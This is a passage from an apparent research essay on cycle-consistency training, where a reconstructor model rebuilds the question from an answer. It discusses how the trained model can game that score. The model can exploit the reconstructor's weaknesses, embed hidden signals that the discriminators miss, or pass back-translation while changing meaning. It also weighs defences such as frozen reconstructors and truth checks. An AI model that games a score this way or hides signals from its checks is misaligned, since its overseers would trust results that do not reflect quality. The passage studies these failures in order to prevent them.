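A program could instead delete only the words the answer shares with the question. This would reduce "The capital of Australia is Sydney" to "Sydney", giving a knowledgeable reconstructor some chance of catching the error. But a paraphrase such as "Australia's seat of government is Sydney" would keep most of its clues to the question, and deleting shared words could damage long answers that need them.

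Freezing the reconstructor prevents it from learning the answering model's habits, which is the main danger in joint training, but the answering model can still learn the reconstructor's weaknesses. Chu and colleagues showed this by holding the trained return network fixed and searching for small changes to a map that would make the network produce a photograph they chose. This worked for almost any map and almost any photograph. Joint training had made that network unusually sensitive, so a reconstructor trained separately should be harder to exploit. The size of the benefit is unknown because none of these experiments compares frozen and jointly trained reconstructors on the same task.

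Freezing the reconstructor also doesn't make the score a fair measure of success. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) trains a model to translate mathematics into Lean, with a frozen model translating back. Its main measure is the same cycle consistency it trains for. Its other measure is whether training damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Neither measure can detect a formal statement that translates back well but means something different from the original.

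A reconstructor that takes no part in training is more useful for evaluation. Bashkirova and colleagues trained one on correct pairs of images and used it only to judge the finished systems, so it can't have learned a code during their training. CycleGAN with noise scored higher on this test (0.230) than the ordinary version (0.203). However, the reconstructor needs correct pairs, which cycle training is supposed to make unnecessary.

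Using several reconstructors during training might help, but this is largely untested. In InterrogateLLM, three models detected invented film casts better than one, and a signal that works on one model may not work on another. But any competent reconstructor can read a restated question, and different models often share popular misconceptions. Bahng and colleagues' repeated drawings don't show whether using different reconstructors would help, because they all came from the same image generator.

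The evidence for a naturalness term is mixed. Xia and colleagues gave theirs a weight of only 0.005 and didn't report what happened without it, so the translators' earlier training on human translations may have done more to keep the French natural. CycleGAN's discriminators penalised unrealistic maps but didn't detect the hidden signals. The script check for Tibetan worked much better because it tested for one fault that a program can recognise reliably. None of these terms would penalise a false statement in natural English, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

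Only a separate check on truth addresses that sentence. The obvious addition to Cycle-Consistent Search would be a test of whether the final answer follows from the search results, but this test would still accept an error in the results. For questions with known answers, the program could reward correctness directly, but reconstruction would then add little unless it also helped with questions whose answers are unknown.

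Even a small set of known answers can show when the score no longer reflects quality. Xia and colleagues could tell that their system's round trips had improved more than its translations only because they also had human translations to compare with.
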